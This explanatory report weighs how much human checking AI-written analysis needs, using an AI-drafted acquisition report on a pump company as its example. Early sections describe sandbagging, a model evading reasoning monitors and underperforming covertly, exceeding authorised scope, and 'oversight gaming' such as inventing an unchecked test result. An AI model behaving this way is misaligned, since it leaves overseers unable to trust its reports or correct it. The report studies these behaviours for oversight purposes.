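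Sandbagging is hard to diagnose because a system without the ability would also get a low score. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, where investigators did worse than chance, Taylor and colleagues knew which models were sandbagging only because they had given those models a secret password. With the password, a sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one task, which proved that it had the ability. Real systems don't come with such a password, so investigators can't check them this way.

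A program that read the models' internal activity correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but it also flagged harmless ones. Training on a correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it did so reliably only when the example came from the same task. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on such examples before measuring what it can do, even if nobody has shown that it is holding back.

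This advice is useful to developers who want to know a model's full ability, but it may not work for every kind of sandbagging. Models trained to underperform unless given a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform without having been trained to. The tasks also had clear right answers, unlike much of the pump report. An investment firm can at least ask its supplier whether the developer has trained the model as advised and what changed.

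### What a system's reasoning can still reveal

Deception and sandbagging would be much easier to identify if overseers could read a system's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a *chain of thought*. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, which it attributed partly to OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought. Penalising suspicious reasoning could teach a model to leave it out.

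OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to underperform in tests without getting caught, it succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, but concluded that auditors need methods besides reading it. OpenAI writes in the model's system card, as quoted by Transformer, that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

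One reason is that Astra needs less written reasoning. Transformer reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that take a human expert about half an hour. A blank record could therefore reflect either honest work or concealment.

These findings don't mean that Astra deceives its users. OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring in the most worrying tests, and considers it better aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI also reports that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised scope 48% of the time and Astra 0%. That test counts actions rather than relying on what the model writes in its reasoning, but the result still depends on whether the model recognises the test. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own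 tests were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra recognised tests so often.

METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to avoid detection. This standard would be unreasonable if no result could ever count in a model's favour. A sharp fall in these tendencies is more convincing when it also appears in ordinary work, on criteria the developer did not use in training, and in records the model cannot edit.

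OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. If the system writing the pump report notes that a reviewer will probably open the patent register, and then looks up the year carefully, it is only metagaming. If it notes that nobody will open the battery tests and invents a result, it is oversight gaming. To tell the two apart, the committee needs to compare any reasoning the system wrote with the files it opened and the figures it reported.

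## How much checking is worth its cost?

The committee could spend weeks having specialists repeat every analysis in the pump report and compare every figure with the system's logs, but at some point another hour of review costs more than it is likely to save. That point depends mainly on how much a mistake would cost and how long it takes to find one.

### How sure does the committee need to be?

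Suppose acting on a sound report brings the firm a value *V*, and acting on an unsound one costs it *L*. If the report is sound with probability *p*, accepting it is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Rejecting it is worth nothing, so the committee should accept when

*p* ≥ *L* / (*V* + *L*).

If a good purchase brings $1 million and a bad one loses $9 million, the committee needs to be 90% sure the purchase is good. The threshold rises if the firm has a decent alternative. If it could instead commission a human-written report worth $500,000 after fees, the threshold would be 95%, because accepting the AI's report would have to be worth more than that.

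A little checking can be worse than none if it costs money without changing the decision. Suppose a committee starts out 50% sure of the report and can only accept or reject it, not have errors corrected. With random spot checks, it needs 53 clean checks of the 80 claims to reach 90%, where accepting just breaks even. After 40 clean checks it is 80% sure and should still reject, so those checks have gained it nothing. A plan of 62 checks would be worth about $280,000 on average, before paying the reviewers. If the committee is already 95% sure, however, even one check might find an error and stop a bad purchase.

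### How much is left for people to check

The *review burden* is the share of a system's output that people must still check to keep errors below a set limit. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured it for six kinds of document work in finance: extracting terms from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under EU rules, summarising filings and comparing filings. Ahuja ran four AI models on each kind of work in three settings, for a total of 72 combinations, and repeated every run three times.

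In the first, plain setting, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline if the document gave no answer. In the third, it did all of this and then checked its output against the source in a second pass.

Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed a demonstration, which required one entirely correct run on one case. Only 32 passed a stricter production test, which required 99% accuracy over all cases and repeats and identical output for identical input. At least 95% of cited passages had to exist, and when a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had to have the higher stated confidence at least 70% of the time. Of the 25 combinations that passed only the demonstration, 22 failed the accuracy requirement and 15 failed the confidence requirement.

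A demonstration can be misleading. One model scored only 32% on reconciling balances. It did about as well as chance at saying whether an account balanced, and it gave the right discrepancy far less often. Someone who asked it only whether an account balanced might have seen it succeed.

Ahuja estimated the review burden by assuming that people check the least confident answers first. Ahuja used half the cases to choose a confidence cut-off meant to leave no more than 1% of answers wrong, then tested it on the other half.

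| Setting | Accuracy | Share people must review | Error limit held | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| Citations, confidence and self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

The plain setting gives people no way to choose what to skip, so it requires full review and never broke the limit. In the table, the second setting broke the limit three times in 20 and self-checking broke it four times, although Ahuja writes that only self-checking did. A difference of one case is weak evidence of which is safer.

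At these rates, specialists would have to review 39 claims in the pump report if the system gave citations and confidence, and 35 if it also checked its own work. Self-checking nearly doubles the running time, from 11.9 to 22.1 seconds, but ten more seconds of computing is worthwhile if specialists have four fewer claims to review. The system's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right in both settings, which is a more serious problem. On average, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 63% of the time without self-checking and 65% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

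The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. At the 44% catch rate that Dong and colleagues found for experts, reviewing every answer in the second setting would reduce the error rate from 5.2% to 2.9%, still well above the limit.

*The Checking Problem* is a preprint by one independent researcher, Ahuja, and its production test reflects one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones. One answer key was wrong at first, so two models lost points for correct answers. Every automatic check missed the error, and Ahuja found it only because a result looked implausible.

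### What review leaves of the time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time an expert would save on GDPval's tasks by trying an AI's draft first. The expert reviews the draft and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the review time, *H* the time the expert needs alone and *w* the share of drafts the expert accepts, the average time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

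Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a draft from GPT-5, which took about 4.5 minutes to produce. GPT-5's drafts beat the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews one draft and does the task themselves when it falls short, the average time is 360 minutes. This is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, and it reduces costs by a factor of 1.18. If the expert instead keeps requesting new drafts until one is acceptable, the work is 1.39 times as fast and costs fall by a factor of 1.63. Without review, GPT-5 would have looked 90 times as fast as the expert.

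By the same formula, AI saves time only if (*M* + *R*)/*H* is less than *w*. With GPT-5, a 2025 model, the expert spends 28% of the usual time getting and reviewing a draft and accepts 39% of drafts, so AI saves a little time. If experts accepted 74% of drafts, roughly the latest win-or-tie rate on GDPval, and nothing else changed, trying the model once per task would make them 1.85 times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* points out that even if every draft were acceptable, experts would be only 3.56 times as fast, because they would still have to review everything.

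These figures could be too low, since many failed drafts need repair rather than a fresh start. They could also be too high, because the analysis leaves out errors that the reviewer misses. *Counting the Bandages* suggests dividing the time AI saves by the number of extra errors that get through, which gives the time per error at which AI no longer saves time overall. With one try, GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task. If five more deliverables in a hundred went out with a serious error, using it would save time only if each error took less than about 15 hours to put right. An error in an internal memo may fall under that limit, but one in a report on buying a company is unlikely to.

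### Is checking cheaper than doing the work?

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, the paper on policing, argues that this saving is largely an illusion for analytical work. To spot an error, a reviewer must know the right analysis or work it out. If she already knows it, she didn't need the system, and if she has to work it out, she repeats the work the system was supposed to save. In the formula, review then takes about as long as doing the work, so AI wouldn't save time even if every draft were perfect.

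The first step doesn't hold for every error. If the pump report gives two different expiry years for the same patent, a reader who knows no patent law can tell that at least one is wrong. The second step doesn't always hold either. A patent attorney could work out the expiry year from the patent's history, but she can look it up in the register in a few minutes.

Checking can also be cheap when the checker already knows where an error might be. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-assistance payments in which staff took about five minutes to check each AI warning. Even when each check took ten minutes, ordinary review alone cost a median of 4.2 times as much as ordinary review combined with checking the warnings. But staff who only check warnings won't find errors the AI missed.

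Other work seems to fit the policing argument well. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line program takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning. It also says that judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. These claims are plausible, but they aren't measurements.

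GDPval's 109-minute reviews took only 27% of the time needed to do the work, but they are weak evidence against the policing argument. The graders were deciding which deliverable was better, not certifying that one was free of errors, and two of them agreed only 71% of the time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of this choice, offers a way to reconcile the short reviews with the policing argument. It assumes that early checks find the obvious errors, while deeper ones take more effort because they require recalculation or a specialist. A quick review can then be worthwhile even though a thorough one takes as much effort as the work.

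In the pump report, the policing argument is strongest for claims such as the one that the patent would keep a competitor out. An attorney may have to read the patent and its rivals herself, no matter who wrote the first draft. The system could still save her time on the report's other claims about patents, so the firm should estimate the cost of checking each claim separately instead of asking whether AI saves time on patent law as a whole.

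### When output grows faster than review

Software companies are already producing more work with AI than their staff can review carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The study measures output in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

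Output per developer roughly doubled within ten months. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment doubled. By these figures, people commented on more pull requests in total, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

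This did the company no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. AI reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The evidence also comes from a single company, where neither developers' use of AI nor the AI labels on pull requests were randomly assigned.

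Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in public AI projects. By June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted code and to 46% for code with no detected AI use. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, so a firm that records only whether someone reviewed the work could miss the decline.

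### Do reviewers lose attention and skill?

One explanation is that reviewers are tired. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, warns that the growing volume of code can cause fatigue and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare occasion when it fails.

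People who approve one routine request after another tend to pay less attention, and they tend to lose skill when they no longer do the underlying work. Newcomers may never acquire that skill. The decline could then reinforce itself, because a developer that trains its system on tired people's approvals will reward work that is easy to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new measurements. Bodkin and colleagues cite some of the best evidence, randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026). Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding faults in code than those who worked without AI, and they weren't significantly faster on average. That supports the concern about newcomers, but it doesn't show that a patent attorney with 20 years' experience will lose her skill by reviewing AI reports.

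Less checking can also be a sensible response to a better system. In the model in *Counting the Bandages*, an error takes *k* minutes to find on average, *r* minutes to repair and *c* minutes to deal with if it gets through. Checking pays only while the chance that a draft contains an undiscovered error is above

*k* / (*c* − *r*).

With values of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, this is 0.85%. A reviewer who follows the rule checks every draft until the remaining chance of an error falls to that level. If the system improves, she reaches that level sooner, but the finished work is no less likely to contain an error. She should stop checking altogether only when drafts start out below 0.85%, and establishing that with 95% confidence would take 352 drafts in a row without an error.

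Underestimating the system's error rate wastes much more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the rate is a tenth of its true value can lose about 34 minutes per draft, including time lost later to missed errors. If she thinks it is ten times its true value, she loses about seven minutes.

Shorter reviews alone therefore don't show whether a reviewer is tired or has adjusted sensibly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which can help distinguish the two. If the attorney now misses planted errors that she used to catch, the firm can give her a break or move her to other work. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's and regularly do some of the work without AI. Tracking review times could give an early warning, but it is also workplace surveillance, and staff who know about it can leave the document open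 for longer.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, whereas an AI agent acts and asks for permission along the way. The distinction is fair for agents that run software, but less so for the pump report, which the committee can read at its own pace.

### Testing whether people still understand the work

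Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly with *comprehension audits*, which they designed for leading AI laboratories. An independent auditor chooses and studies a piece of work, then calls in the people responsible at short notice for an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes. They must explain to the auditor how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display documents, but not to answer questions. No single person needs to know everything, as long as someone in the group understands each important part.

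The auditor gives a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the laboratory may not release anything that depends on the work until someone has closed the gap. A team that fails repeatedly loses its right to release new work. Individuals face no punishment, so they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

If a quarter of a laboratory's work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than an isolated gap.

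Nobody has piloted the idea yet, and passing the test wouldn't prove the work is correct, since people can understand an analysis and still share its mistake. But a simple version would suit the investment firm. Someone could ask the people who approved the pump report what would happen to the revenue forecast if the patent expired three years earlier. If none of them can answer without asking the AI, nobody has really reviewed the link between the patent and the forecast.

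### Ten hours for the pump report

Suppose the firm can pay for ten hours of specialists' time. Software has already checked 30 of the 80 claims. Of the other 50, ten decide whether the purchase makes sense, two in each field. The expected benefit of a check is

chance that the claim is wrong × chance that the reviewer notices × cost of the error.

Dividing this by the minutes the check takes shows which checks should come first. The examples below assume that each claim has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and that an error in a deciding claim leads to the $9 million loss. The times and the smaller costs are also invented.

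| Claim | Minutes | Chance of noticing an error | Cost of an error | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year the patent expires | 10 | 100% | $9 million | $22,500 |
| What the trial shows | 30 | 44% | $9 million | $3,300 |
| An ordinary engineering figure | 15 | 44% | $20,000 | $15 |
| The company's office address | 5 | 100% | $200 | $1 |

If a specialist costs $300 an hour, or $5 a minute, only the address isn't worth checking. The firm could divide its ten hours like this, in minutes:

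| Field | Listing issues before reading | Two deciding claims | Two random claims | Links to other fields | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical evidence | 10 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 120 |
| Engineering | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Patent law | 10 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 110 |
| Accounting | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| Regulation | 10 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 120 |
| Reserve | | | | | 60 |

The deciding claims get the most time because each specialist should answer the question herself before reading the system's answer. Accounting needs the least time overall, since software has recalculated the sums, but it needs the most time for checking links to the other parts, because the forecast uses their figures. The specialists also check random claims in case the firm has misjudged which claims matter.

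The reserved hour is for following up on what the review finds. If the attorney finds that the patent expires in 2031, not 2034, she can use the hour to check six more patent claims at ten minutes each. The accountant then has to redo the forecast, and the firm should count that as a cost of repairing the report rather than reviewing it.

Before any review, the chance that all ten deciding claims are right is 78% (0.975¹⁰), assuming independent errors. If the specialists notice 44% of errors and find none in these claims, the chance rises to 87%, below the 90% the committee needs. If they notice 80% and find none, it rises to 95%. A second set of specialists with the same 44% catch rate would need another 250 minutes to check the deciding claims and would cost $1,250. If they missed errors independently of the first set and also found nothing, the chance would reach 92%. Accepting the report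 would then be worth about $230,000 on average, whereas after only the first review at the 44% catch rate, the committee should have rejected it.

Thirty claims would still be unchecked. If they all resemble the engineering figure, checking them would take seven and a half hours, cost $2,250 and avoid an expected loss of $6,600. Ten hours of checking is too little for a purchase of this size.
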